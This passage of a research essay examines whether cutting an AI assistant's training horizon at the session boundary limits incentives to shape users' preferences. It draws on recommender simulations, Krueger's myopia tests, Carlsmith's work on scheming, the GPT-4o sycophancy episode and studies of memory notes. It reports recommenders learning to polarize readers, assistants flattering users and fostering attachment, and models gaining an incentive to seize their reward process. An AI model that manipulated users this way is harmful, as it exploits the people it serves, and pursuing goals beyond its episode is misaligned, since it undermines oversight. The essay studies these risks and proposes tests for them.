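| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies users asked to regenerate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
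| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10 in 100 users of the ordinary chatbot were still active on day 30, a gain of 30.3% would raise that to about 13. The margins of error for retention are around 4.5 points, so the order of the last two reward models is uncertain.

None of the three reward models received data on whether users came back, yet all three increased retention, and the relative gains grew over the month. The model that lengthened conversations the most produced the smallest gain in retention, so a developer who looked only at engagement within a session would have chosen the wrong model for retention and might have underestimated how strongly the second model affected later visits.

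### How a short horizon can still reward returns

Chai's result is possible because a short-run event can carry information about the future. Let $a$ be a way of replying and $x$ an event in the session, such as whether the user asks for another reply. If the reply affects the chance of a return only through this event, then

$$P(\text{return} \mid a) = \sum_x P(x \mid a)\, P(\text{return} \mid x)$$

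Suppose 30% of users return after accepting a reply and 20% return after asking for another. If users accept replies in one style 90% of the time, 29% of them return. If they accept replies in another style 70% of the time, 27% return. A reward for return visits would favour the first style. So would a reward for accepted replies, even if the training horizon ended as soon as the user accepted the reply.

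The same can happen with an assistant whose horizon ends with the session. Whether the reward then favours preference shaping depends on why the event predicts a return. Training favours sensible replies if users accept replies for making sense, but if users accept them because the chatbot is flattering, and the flattery makes users more attached to it, training favours the attachment too. Ending the horizon there removes the direct credit for later visits but not this indirect credit.

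Irvine and colleagues didn't measure what users wanted from the chatbot, or from other people, at the start and end of the month. The gain in retention could have come from fewer nonsensical replies, from growing attachment or from both. The chatbot was also far weaker than current ones, so it had plenty of room to improve without manipulating users.

### Simulated users whose preferences can change

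Testing whether a longer horizon rewards preference change requires knowing what users want at each moment, which is possible with simulated users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represented each simulated user's preference as a direction on a circle. Users whose preferences lay in two regions of the circle chose more predictably, which made it easier to show them things they liked. Users gradually moved towards preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy.

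The researchers trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize engagement over a longer horizon. They then scored the items users chose by three sets of preferences: the ones users had at the time, the ones they had at the start, and the ones they would have developed under random recommendations, which approximated having no recommender.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
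|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender increased engagement by 31%, but users ended up choosing items they would originally have scored at about zero. It also drove most users' preferences into one small region. The short-horizon recommender moved preferences in the same direction, but much less.

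The penalty added the other two scores to the reward, so the recommender gained less from items users liked only because it had changed them. With this reward, the longer horizon did better than the short one on both of those scores. This suggests a long horizon can help avoid unwanted change if the reward penalizes that change. But a penalty that keeps people close to their earlier preferences can also discourage changes they would welcome.

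A real company can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices and used it to predict the effects of a new recommender. The model overestimated the total of the three scores for a long-horizon recommender trained on simulated users without the penalty (7.17, when the true total was 3.36), but it correctly ranked this recommender below the one with the penalty.

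### Polarizing a reader in thirty recommendations

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* describes a simpler simulation in which a recommender chooses 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and earns a reward for each click. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes simulated left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on articles from their own side. The researchers based this effect loosely on studies of polarization on social media.

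The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It first inferred which side a user was on, then showed them mainly articles from the other side, and finally showed them articles from their own side, which they were now more likely to click. It did the same with users who weren't in its training. It didn't polarize centrists, whose preferences it couldn't change in a way that increased clicks overall.

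A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Suppose eight right-wing articles raise the chance of clicking on a left-wing article to 75%, the maximum in the simulation. By showing those eight instead of left-wing articles, the recommender loses 2.4 expected clicks. It then gains 0.35 expected clicks on each left-wing article it shows, so it recovers the loss after seven more articles.

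A reward for single clicks would discourage this strategy, but cutting the horizon at the end of the session might not. Kuaishou shows six videos at a time, so 30 recommendations would take only five requests, which could easily fit into one visit.

A simple, honest policy earned nearly as much as the polarizing one. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the episode, then stuck with whichever source had done best. Training still settled on the polarizing strategy in every run.

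Real users may not behave like this. Few people are likely to change their politics after eight articles, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change users. Both experiments show that recommenders and chatbots can learn to exploit such an incentive, but they don't show how common or strong these incentives are on real platforms.

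### Two explanations for a return visit

A longer horizon can reduce clickbait, but it can also reward a system for changing what users want so that they are easier to keep. The first effect has some support from live tests, especially of Pinterest's penalty for images that users abandon. The second has support only from simulations, partly because companies record clicks, saves and return visits but usually not changes in what users want.

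The two effects can also occur together, as in the hypothetical recommender that stops showing clickbait but learns to addict users. Both changes would increase retention, so a live test with randomly assigned users can show that the new version brought people back, but not why.

An average also doesn't show who changed. Next-day retention rises by 0.05 percentage points whether everyone becomes very slightly more likely to return or one user in 2,000 goes from never returning the next day to always returning. The second case would be more worrying, particularly if those users were unusually susceptible to influence.

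Retention is even harder to interpret for an assistant that people use to get things done. Someone whose tax return is finished may not come back until next year, while someone who got a wrong answer may return the next morning to fix it, so a reward for return visits would favour the worse answer. For a companion chatbot, a daily visit could mean that the user enjoys the conversations or that they have stopped calling their friends.

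To distinguish these cases, developers would have to measure things that visit data doesn't include, such as whether the task succeeded, how users spend their time elsewhere and whether they endorse the change in their habits.

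## Does a cut in the training code really limit the incentive?

Training code can end an episode when the user leaves and still reward the assistant for what that user does next week. Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm, how developers calculate the rewards and how a company decides which version to release. In simple experiments, the most direct training methods exclude rewards that come after the cut. Several other common practices bring later rewards back into training, some in full and some only weakly.

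### What counts as an episode?

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well during training to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural unit that developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a chatbot. The incentivized episode is the time after an action over which training actively penalizes the model for ignoring consequences. A consequence falls within the incentivized episode only if it happens and then affects an update to the model.

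The incentivized episode can't be longer than the training run. If training lasts from 1 January to 1 July, the episode can last at most six months, though it may be much shorter. If a company keeps retraining an assistant on its own users, training has no such end date.

The two kinds of episode often coincide, because developers tend to give the reward at the end of the unit they call an episode and then reset the environment. But Carlsmith warns against assuming that they do. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, so a developer might call each token an episode. This would be misleading, because training also improves the model's computation at one token for predicting later tokens.

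His main example is an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode. Over 30 days, an agent that always gives earns 290 points and one that always takes earns 30, so any training that adds up rewards across days will favour giving.

As Carlsmith understands it, a basic policy gradient method, which makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them, learns to take. On any given day, the agent has either inherited 10 points or not, so it chooses between 10 and 11 points or between 0 and 1. Taking earns 1 more point in both cases. The agent gets the inherited points whichever action it chooses, so on average they don't reinforce one action more than the other. However, he is unsure whether this holds for every variant, and would want to work through the details of a training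 process before relying on it.

### A test for learners that should ignore the future

Krueger and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2020. Their agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating costs half a point now and adds a full point to the next step:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
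| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives the higher reward at the current step, but an agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, less than the 0 it would earn by always cooperating. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so that only the current reward should count, and counted an agent as failing the test if it mostly cooperated.

Agents trained with a basic policy gradient method almost always passed, but those trained with Q-learning sometimes failed. Q-learning estimates the reward for each action, here as the average reward the action has earned so far, and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent learned to cooperate most of the time, even though its algorithm ignored all future reward.

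This happened because the averages mixed up the effect of an action with the circumstances in which the agent took it. In the failed runs, both averages settled at about −0.07. Given the payoffs, about 93% of the cooperative moves must have followed another cooperative move, compared with only 43% of the defections. When the agent defected several times in a row, it earned −0.5 each time after the first, which lowered the average for defecting until cooperation looked just as good.

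The failures occurred only when Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous move to "cooperate". Without this setup, Q-learning always learned to defect. The result shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it doesn't show that such failures are common.

### Adding an outer loop

An outer loop is selection applied on top of ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner was still trained to maximize only its current reward, and selection used only the reward from the last step before each comparison. Yet large populations with frequent comparisons often learned to cooperate.

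A learner that cooperates now has probably been cooperating for a while, so it benefits from its own previous move. It scores better than a steady defector when the outer loop compares them, so the outer loop copies it. Another outer loop adjusted the agent to maximize total reward over one or more steps, and cooperation appeared only when the total covered more than one. An outer loop can therefore favour behaviour that brings reward later, either by adding up rewards over a longer period or by picking learners that have already benefited from their earlier behaviour.

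The researchers then tried the outer loop on a simulated news recommender, in which seeing an article always made a user more interested in its topic. Selecting recommenders for accuracy made them accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, which suggests less accurate ones couldn't exploit the incentive.

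Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to a rival. In the prisoner's dilemma, this stopped Q-learning from ever settling on cooperation and reduced cooperation under population-based training to nearly the level without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

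Context swapping didn't reduce the drift in the recommender simulation. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable there because the sets of users grow so different that the best recommendations for one are no longer the best for another. An assistant that remembers its users would have a similar problem, since each swap would move it away from the people it had learned about.

### What about language models?

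Since then, researchers have trained language models on related games, but these experiments don't test whether credit leaks past the end of an episode. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained in a straightforward way on social dilemmas fail to cooperate. Models trained with a method that accounts for how other agents learn do learn tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Those models played repeated rounds against other agents, so cooperating could increase their reward within the episode.

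A direct test would be to fine-tune a language model on Krueger's game with a reward for the current step only. No one seems to have published such a test. Prompting a finished model to play the game would be a poor substitute, because the game is meant to test learning algorithms, and a finished model might cooperate because it is imitating people or has read about the game.

For assistants, then, the claim that a cut limits the incentive under policy gradients depends on reasoning about the algorithm and on experiments with very small agents. The reasoning is fairly strong, but it applies only if nothing else in the process reintroduces later rewards.

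### A value estimate at the cut

Many algorithms credit a step with its own reward plus an estimate of the reward still to come. As described earlier, they drop this estimate at a termination but may keep it at a truncation, or time-out. In symbols, the training target for a step is

$$y_t = r_t + I\,\gamma\,V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $V(s_{t+1})$ is the estimated value of the situation that follows, and $I$ is 0 at a termination and 1 at a time-out.

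In the earlier numerical example, shaping a user's preferences lowers the reward by 3 points in the first session and raises it by 1 point in each later one. With a discount factor of 0.9 per session, those later points are worth 10 at the start of the second session. If the code treats the end of the first session as a termination, the return from shaping is −3. If the code treats it as a time-out, the return is −3 + 0.9 × 10 = +6, the same as with no cut.

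The estimate has to reflect that changed users give better ratings. It can if some training sessions begin with users the assistant has already changed. If every session begins with a new simulated user, there is no direct evidence about returning users, and the estimate can only be extrapolated from what happens within sessions.

In robotics research, developers keep the estimate deliberately. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* recommends this when an agent learns from short episodes but must then act for an indefinite period, and tests some of its simulated robots for up to a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from treating time-outs this way, and says that developers often overlook the choice or don't document it. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the practice as standard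 for methods that learn from stored experience.

A developer who uses such an algorithm to train an assistant can close this leak by marking the end of the session as a termination. Methods that score a finished conversation and use no value estimate don't have the leak.

### A one-turn reward that predicts the rest

A learned reward can also include later outcomes. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO* (Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Meta for an assistant that suggests messages for a business to send to its customers. The reward is 1 if the customer says they will do what the business wants, such as buying something or sharing contact details, and 0 otherwise. The reward may come many messages after the suggestion that helped produce it.

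Their method turns this into a series of one-turn problems:

1. The company releases the current model and records whole conversations.
2. For each suggestion, a program calculates the discounted reward that followed in the rest of the conversation.
3. A second model learns to predict this quantity from the conversation so far and the suggestion. Its prediction is called a Q-value.
4. An ordinary one-turn algorithm trains the assistant, using the Q-value as the reward for each reply.
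5. The company releases the new model and repeats the process.

Suppose asking a customer about their kitchen leads to a sale 12% of the time, and quoting a price immediately leads to one 8% of the time. Without discounting, the question gets a reward of 0.12 and the quote gets 0.08. The training code presents a prompt, scores one reply and stops, but the score depends on what usually happens later.

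Jiang and colleagues prove that if the new model's replies have Q-values at least as high on average as the old model's in every situation, its results over whole conversations will be at least as good. They note that this result is standard in reinforcement learning, and their contribution is to show that developers can use it with existing one-turn tools. They say live experiments are under way but report no results.

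In their set-up, the rewards count only what happens before the customer does what the business wants or either side stops replying. The method doesn't require this cutoff. If a developer calculated the rewards over six months of visits, the same code would still train one reply at a time, but with a horizon of six months. Chai's reward models, which increased retention by predicting events within a conversation, had a weaker version of this effect.

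Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode doesn't neatly cover this case. It excludes any influence that depends on a prediction of later consequences, though he acknowledges that a perfect prediction would produce the same updates as the consequences themselves. The distinction makes little practical difference for preference shaping, because an assistant trained on an accurate forecast of next month's ratings has the same incentive as one trained on the ratings.

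### Training data from changed users

When a company retrains an assistant on its users' feedback, some of those users have already spent months with an earlier version. Suppose half of them have had a flattering version and half a plain one, and that flattery has made the first group easier to please. Their ratings might look like this:

| User | Rating of a plain reply | Rating of a flattering reply |
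|---|---|---|
| Used the plain version | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Used the flattering version | 7.5 | 7.3 |

Both groups prefer the plain reply by 0.2 points. But if each group mostly sees replies from its own version, the data will contain plain replies rated 7.0 and flattering replies rated 7.3. An algorithm that pools the ratings and reinforces the highest-rated replies will reinforce flattery, because it attributes the effect of earlier sessions to the latest reply. Q-learning made the same mistake in the prisoner's dilemma.

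Comparing two replies to the same user at the same moment avoids the mistake. OpenAI appears to have collected this kind of data for GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for a long time. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that GPT-4o's training drew on side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day.

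If months of flattery have led users to prefer flattering replies, they will choose those replies in side-by-side comparisons, and the next version will learn to flatter more. The earlier version received no credit for changing these users, so it had no incentive to do so. But a cut at the end of the session doesn't stop their preferences from drifting from one version to the next.

### Choosing versions by A/B test

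Companies also use A/B tests to decide which versions to release. If a company releases only the updates that bring users back more often, it selects for retention even if the training code never counts anything after a session ends. If the updates were random, this would be a form of evolution. It also resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for an update that passes the test and 0 for one that fails.

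In one respect, such a test is the opposite of context swapping. To find out whether a version brings people back, the company has to keep each person on the same version for days or weeks. If a version changes its users, any resulting benefit therefore counts toward that version's own results.

The selection is weak, however. Accepting or rejecting an update provides at most one bit of information, so 50 decisions in a year provide at most 50 bits. A single rating on a scale from 1 to 10 can provide about 3 bits, and training can use millions of ratings. Krueger and colleagues needed large populations and frequent comparisons to get cooperation, but a company usually compares a few versions every few weeks. Carlsmith expects outer loops to exert much less pressure than gradient training, and thinks the vaguest ones, such as researchers picking the algorithms that work best, can be safely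 ignored when estimating the chance of scheming.

I think weak selection deserves more attention for preference shaping than this suggests. A few A/B tests couldn't produce an elaborate strategy for manipulating users from nothing. But if ordinary training has already produced five candidates that differ mainly in how much they flatter users, one test is enough to select the most flattering.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

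OpenAI came close to this situation in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, encourage their anger and support impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

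Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, that the A/B test compared a handful of candidates. Four employees told them that users preferred the replies of the version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure for OpenAI.

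Later visits may therefore have helped HH win, even though its training rewards didn't need to include them. The case doesn't show how much those visits mattered, because users also preferred HH's replies directly. OpenAI traced the flattery to training on ratings of individual replies, so the outer loop seems to have favoured a flattering version that short-horizon training had already produced.

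OpenAI itself thought the horizon had been too short. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But a longer-term measure could also reward making users attached, as it can with recommenders, and the return visits to HH suggest that it wouldn't necessarily have caught the problem.

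OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company cares less about time spent than about whether users have done what they came for. It adds that OpenAI watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It doesn't say that return visits are part of the training reward, but if they influence which versions the company releases, they still affect the behaviour users encounter.

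OpenAI doesn't select only for retention. After the April update, it committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and struck some users as cold. But the pressure to retain users remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

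### Goals that reach past the horizon

Even if a developer closes all these leaks, so that nothing after a session affects training, the assistant could still end up with a goal that extends beyond the session. Carlsmith's example is a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It might learn to want coins within the ten minutes or over all time. If both goals lead to the same behaviour during training, they earn the same reward, so the reward can't favour the shorter-term one.

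An assistant rewarded for satisfying users could similarly learn the goal of satisfying a user in the current session or the goal of keeping them satisfied in general. The two goals might never conflict in training if the simulated users disappear after one session. They could conflict after release, when real users come back and the assistant has a persistent memory of them.

Carlsmith's argument for expecting short-term goals is that training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about anything beyond the incentivized episode. Training also penalizes a model that gives up reward within the episode for something later. For example, an assistant that annoyed its training users in order to change them would lose reward and become less likely to do it again.

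A reader commenting on Carlsmith's post disputes the importance he gives to directness. Rewards inside an episode can make a goal that extends beyond it more likely if that goal tends to accompany good performance inside the episode. The reader compares this to keeping a number small, which also keeps its square small, so it hardly matters which of the two we control directly. For instance, developers might reward a model for behaviour that suggests it cares about later consequences. All the rewards would fall inside the episode, but the developers would be trying to produce a goal that extends past it.

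Carlsmith acknowledges that a long-term goal can sometimes earn more reward than a short-term one, perhaps because it is simpler and leaves the model more capacity for the task. He also describes developers who want a model to increase a company's long-term profit and therefore reward short-term actions that look likely to increase it. He still calls such goals "beyond-episode", because the training updates never depend on the later consequences themselves.

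Removing later rewards takes away one reason for the assistant to influence users across sessions, but the objection seems right that a cut can't guarantee what the assistant will care about. The strength of the indirect pressure is still an open question, and neither Carlsmith nor the comment offers experiments that measure it.

Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make a model somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode. A model trained on the consequences of its actions over a month gets more practice at predicting and reasoning about distant effects, and could apply those skills to a goal that extends beyond that month. He also has what he calls a very hazy intuition that such a model is more likely to come to care about the indefinite future than one trained on five-minute episodes.

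He adds that even a model that pursues only reward within the episode becomes more dangerous as the episode lengthens. If the episode lasted a month, the model would have an incentive to help seize control of the process that assigns its reward, provided this would increase its reward before the month ended. Both points are reasons to prefer a session-boundary limit to one that lasts for months, whether or not the longer horizon would reward preference shaping.

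### How a developer could find the real horizon

Carlsmith recommends looking closely at the training process and then running experiments. For an assistant with a session-boundary limit, a developer would need to check whether the code treats the end of a session as a termination, what data the reward model learned from, whether ratings from different users are pooled, and which measures the company uses to decide what to release.

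The developer could then test whether later ratings affect the credit given to earlier replies. Using a log in which the same person used the assistant on Tuesday and Wednesday, the developer would alter Wednesday's ratings, retrain the reward model and any value estimate on the altered log, and recalculate the update for Tuesday's replies. If the cut works, the update should be identical. Without the retraining, the check would miss later rewards that affect the update through the reward model or value estimate.

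A further experiment would adapt Krueger's test to simulated users who return. The developer picks a harmless habit that has no other use, such as ending a reply with a remark about the weather. The remark lowers the rating by 1 point in the current session and raises it by 3 points in the next. Training should make the remark rarer if the horizon ends with the session. If the remark becomes more common, the next session's rating is reinforcing it despite the cut.

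The developer could move the 3 points to the second, fifth or tenth session afterwards, which would show how far the real horizon extends. Running the test with gradient training alone, and again with the selection of versions included, would help show which of the two causes the leak. The developer could also give the 3 points to a different assistant's next session, as in context swapping. If the remark then disappears, the assistant had been learning it from its own later rewards.

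If the assistant doesn't make the remark under the session cut, the cut may not be the reason. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because the incentive is too weak or the learner hasn't trained for long enough. The developer should therefore first extend the horizon to two sessions and confirm that the assistant learns to make the remark. If it doesn't, the absence of the remark under the session cut is not evidence that the cut works.

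These checks measure what training rewards, so they can't rule out a goal that extends further into the future than the rewards do. To test for such a goal, a developer would have to give the finished assistant returning users and a memory of them, and see whether it accepts a worse rating today to get better ones later.

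## Which tasks outlast a session, and what does a session cut cost them?

If the horizon ends with the session, the assistant gets no direct credit for groundwork that helps only after the user comes back. The loss is small when users can judge the groundwork the same day, and larger when they can't, as with the notes an assistant keeps about them. These notes can also take about as long to produce a net gain in reward as shaping users' preferences does, so a horizon long enough to reward the notes may reward the shaping too.

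### Work that continues after the user leaves

| Work | A useful early step | When it helps | When the task ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software project | Writing tests for an old module | When someone changes the module weeks later | At release, or never if the software needs upkeep |
| Research | Recording which explanations the data rule out | When a new result revives one of them | When the user accepts the findings |
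| Long document | Agreeing on an outline | When later chapters have to fit together | When the user submits it |
| Study | Making the student solve a problem unaided | In the exam or the next course | At the exam, or at no clear point |
| Health goal | Asking why the last diet failed | Over the following months | At no clear point |

If the horizon extends to the end of the task, training can credit the tests, the record of explanations and the outline, because the project is still open when they prove useful. Training that stops counting rewards at the end of the session credits none of the five steps directly. It can even discourage them, since each takes time that the assistant could spend on something the user would see and rate that day.

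Users can make up part of this loss by judging groundwork in advance. A doctoral student who reads an outline can often tell that it will make later chapters easier, so their rating at the end of the session reflects the benefit they expect. That forecast may be wrong, and users make no forecast about work they never look at. Many people will read an outline, but few will read the tests for an old module, and even fewer will check the notes an assistant keeps about its users.

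### Longer tasks don't always need more sessions

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a 50% time horizon for AI models, which is the length of task a model should complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 it was about an hour. Three more doublings would take about 11 months and bring it to 216 hours, or more than five working weeks.

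The lengths are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

These figures are hours of skilled human work, not hours or sessions with a user. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says they come mostly from timing professionals on the same tasks, and that AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model might therefore finish a 27-hour task in an afternoon, after a single instruction. In such cases, a longer time horizon makes the task and the session end together more often. For example, a website that used to take a dozen conversations might now take one.

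METR's tasks also leave out much of what spreads real work over many sessions. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer with little background could do in two hours.

Tasks that depend on judgment are more likely to need the user to come back. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. When no program can check the result, a person has to read drafts and redirect the work, which will often take several sessions. People may also hand over larger projects as models improve, and Cursor already expects users of its coding agents to check in only every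 few hours.

### How often do people resume the same work?

Public usage data don't show which tasks outlast a session. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) classifies each message in a set of real conversations by its relation to what came before. It found that 57.0% of user messages extended or deepened the previous task, 12.5% made a completely new request, and 25.2% were first requests. The last figure implies an average of about four user messages per conversation. But the labels cover only one conversation at a time, so they don't show whether anyone returned to a task on another day.

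*The New Shape of Search* doesn't settle the question either, since a provider's sessions are not reliable labels for tasks.

ByteDance, which makes the assistant Doubao, has data that come closer. In *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that suggests opening questions to users. To train it, they compared summaries of each user's sessions and marked an earlier session whenever a later one returned to the same interest. They don't report how often this happened. An interest is also broader than a task, since someone who asks about running shoes in March and marathon training in June has returned to the same interest with a new task.

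Without such figures, we can't say what share of assistant use a session-boundary limit would affect, but we can work out how it would affect one kind of groundwork.

### A note that pays from the third session

In the earlier numerical example, shaping lost 3 points in the first session and gained 1 in each later one. Suppose instead that the assistant pauses to confirm and write down that the user wants metric units and short answers. The interruption loses 1 point in that session, and the note gains 1 point in each later one.

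| Training horizon | Note about the user | Shaping |
|---|---|---|
| One session | −1 | −3 |
| Two sessions | 0 | −2 |
| Three sessions | +1 | −1 |
| Four sessions | +2 | 0 |
| Five sessions | +3 | +1 |

A one-session horizon never rewards writing the note, however long the user stays. A horizon must cover at least three sessions to reward the note and at least five to reward shaping. Only a cut after the third session would both reward the note and discourage shaping.

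Even this gap closes if shaping loses 1 point rather than 3, because it then earns exactly as much as the note at every horizon, and no cut can reward one without the other. If shaping loses only 0.5 points, it yields a net gain from the second session, before the note does. A cut can therefore reward the note without rewarding the shaping only if the note loses fewer points relative to what it gains in each later session.

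Writing the note might also have no effect on the user's rating, for instance if the assistant writes it after the user has left. A one-session horizon based on that rating then doesn't discourage notes, but it also doesn't reward useful notes more than useless ones.

The note and the shaping are rewarded at similar times because both make later sessions go better. The note helps the assistant adapt to the user, whereas shaping changes the user so that they are easier to satisfy. To reward the note without rewarding the shaping, developers may have to look at what earns the reward as well as when it arrives.

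### Twenty sessions with the same user

*MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how much notes of this kind help. The study used 100 simulated users, each with a personality and three preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as giving concise answers that end with the key points. Each user brought the assistant 20 problems from each of five question sets, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge and medicine. Each problem had its own session, so every assistant was tested over 10,000 sessions.

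A session worked as follows:

1. The user describes a problem that only they can see in full.
2. The assistant asks questions and explains, for at most 10 turns.
3. The user keeps a draft answer, which the assistant can't see, and updates it only when a reply is helpful and follows their preferences.
4. If a reply breaks a preference, the user points this out instead of updating the draft.
5. After the session, an assistant with memory writes a reflection on what the user wants and updates its notes. It reads these notes at the start of the next session.

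The researchers measured task success (the accuracy of the user's final draft), user effort (the number of times per session that the user had to enforce a preference), and conversation length (counting each side's messages separately). The results below are averages over all five sets of problems.

| Model and set-up | Task success | User effort | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, no memory | 36.21% | 2.67 | 14.81 |
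| Qwen-2.5-7B, memory | 35.18% | 2.62 | 14.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, memory and training | 39.64% | 2.01 | 14.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no memory | 34.04% | 2.63 | 15.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, memory | 35.51% | 2.11 | 14.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, memory and training | 36.75% | 1.85 | 14.36 |
| gpt-oss-20b, no memory | 42.35% | 3.00 | 15.42 |
| gpt-oss-20b, memory | 45.47% | 2.65 | 14.17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no memory | 41.78% | 2.98 | 15.96 |
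| Llama-3.3-70B, memory | 46.38% | 1.96 | 14.53 |

Memory alone raised task success for three of the four models. For the largest one, it also reduced user effort by about a third. These gains came from instructing the models to reflect and take notes, without any reinforcement learning. Users can therefore still benefit from notes if the reinforcement learning horizon is cut at the end of the session, provided that instructions are enough to produce good ones.

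Qwen-2.5-7B's task success was 1.03 percentage points lower with memory than without it, but after training it was 3.43 points higher than without memory.

For Llama-3.3-70B, user effort and conversation length improved fastest in the first five sessions and levelled off towards the last ten. The advantage in task success tended to grow, but it varied a lot and was close to zero in some sessions. If real users are similar, a note about them starts to help soon after the assistant writes it, and a horizon of a few sessions would capture some of the benefit.

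However, the simulation favours memory. Its users learn nothing from a correct explanation in the wrong style, while a real person would usually learn something, as Mehri and colleagues acknowledge. The users' preferences also stay fixed for all 20 sessions, so the assistant can't gain by changing them.

Each session here is also a complete task, and these notes help with the next problem rather than the current one. A limit at the end of the task would therefore withhold credit for them, just as a limit at the end of the session would. A limit at the end of the task can credit a thesis outline, because the outline helps with later work on the same thesis.

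### A reward that never leaves the session

Mehri and colleagues trained the note-taking without counting anything from later sessions. The reward for a reflection $r$ is

$$R(r, \varepsilon) = R_{\text{coverage}}(r, \varepsilon) + R_{\text{format}}(r)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the set of messages in which the user enforced a preference during that session. A language model gives the coverage score by judging how fully the reflection covers these preferences without inventing others. The format score rewards well-structured output. If the user asked for metric units and shorter answers, a reflection that records only the units gets less reward, whether or not the user comes back.

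This works because the researchers trained the model to produce a complete record of the current session's preferences, which they assumed would help in later sessions. They used those later sessions only to test the assumption. The gain didn't come entirely from this reward, though. Both small models learned to imitate example reflections before reinforcement learning, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two stages.

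The assistant can't increase this reward by changing the user, because it writes the reflection after the conversation has ended, when it can no longer affect what the user said.

Mehri and colleagues also ran a study with 19 people, who each worked through three sessions in a row with an ordinary assistant and three with one that had memory. Some worked only on code, and others on a mix of writing, mathematics and code. In the coding group, the median conversation took 8 turns in the first session with either assistant. By the third, it took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. In the mixed group, the median fell from 6 turns to 4 with memory and stayed at 8 without.

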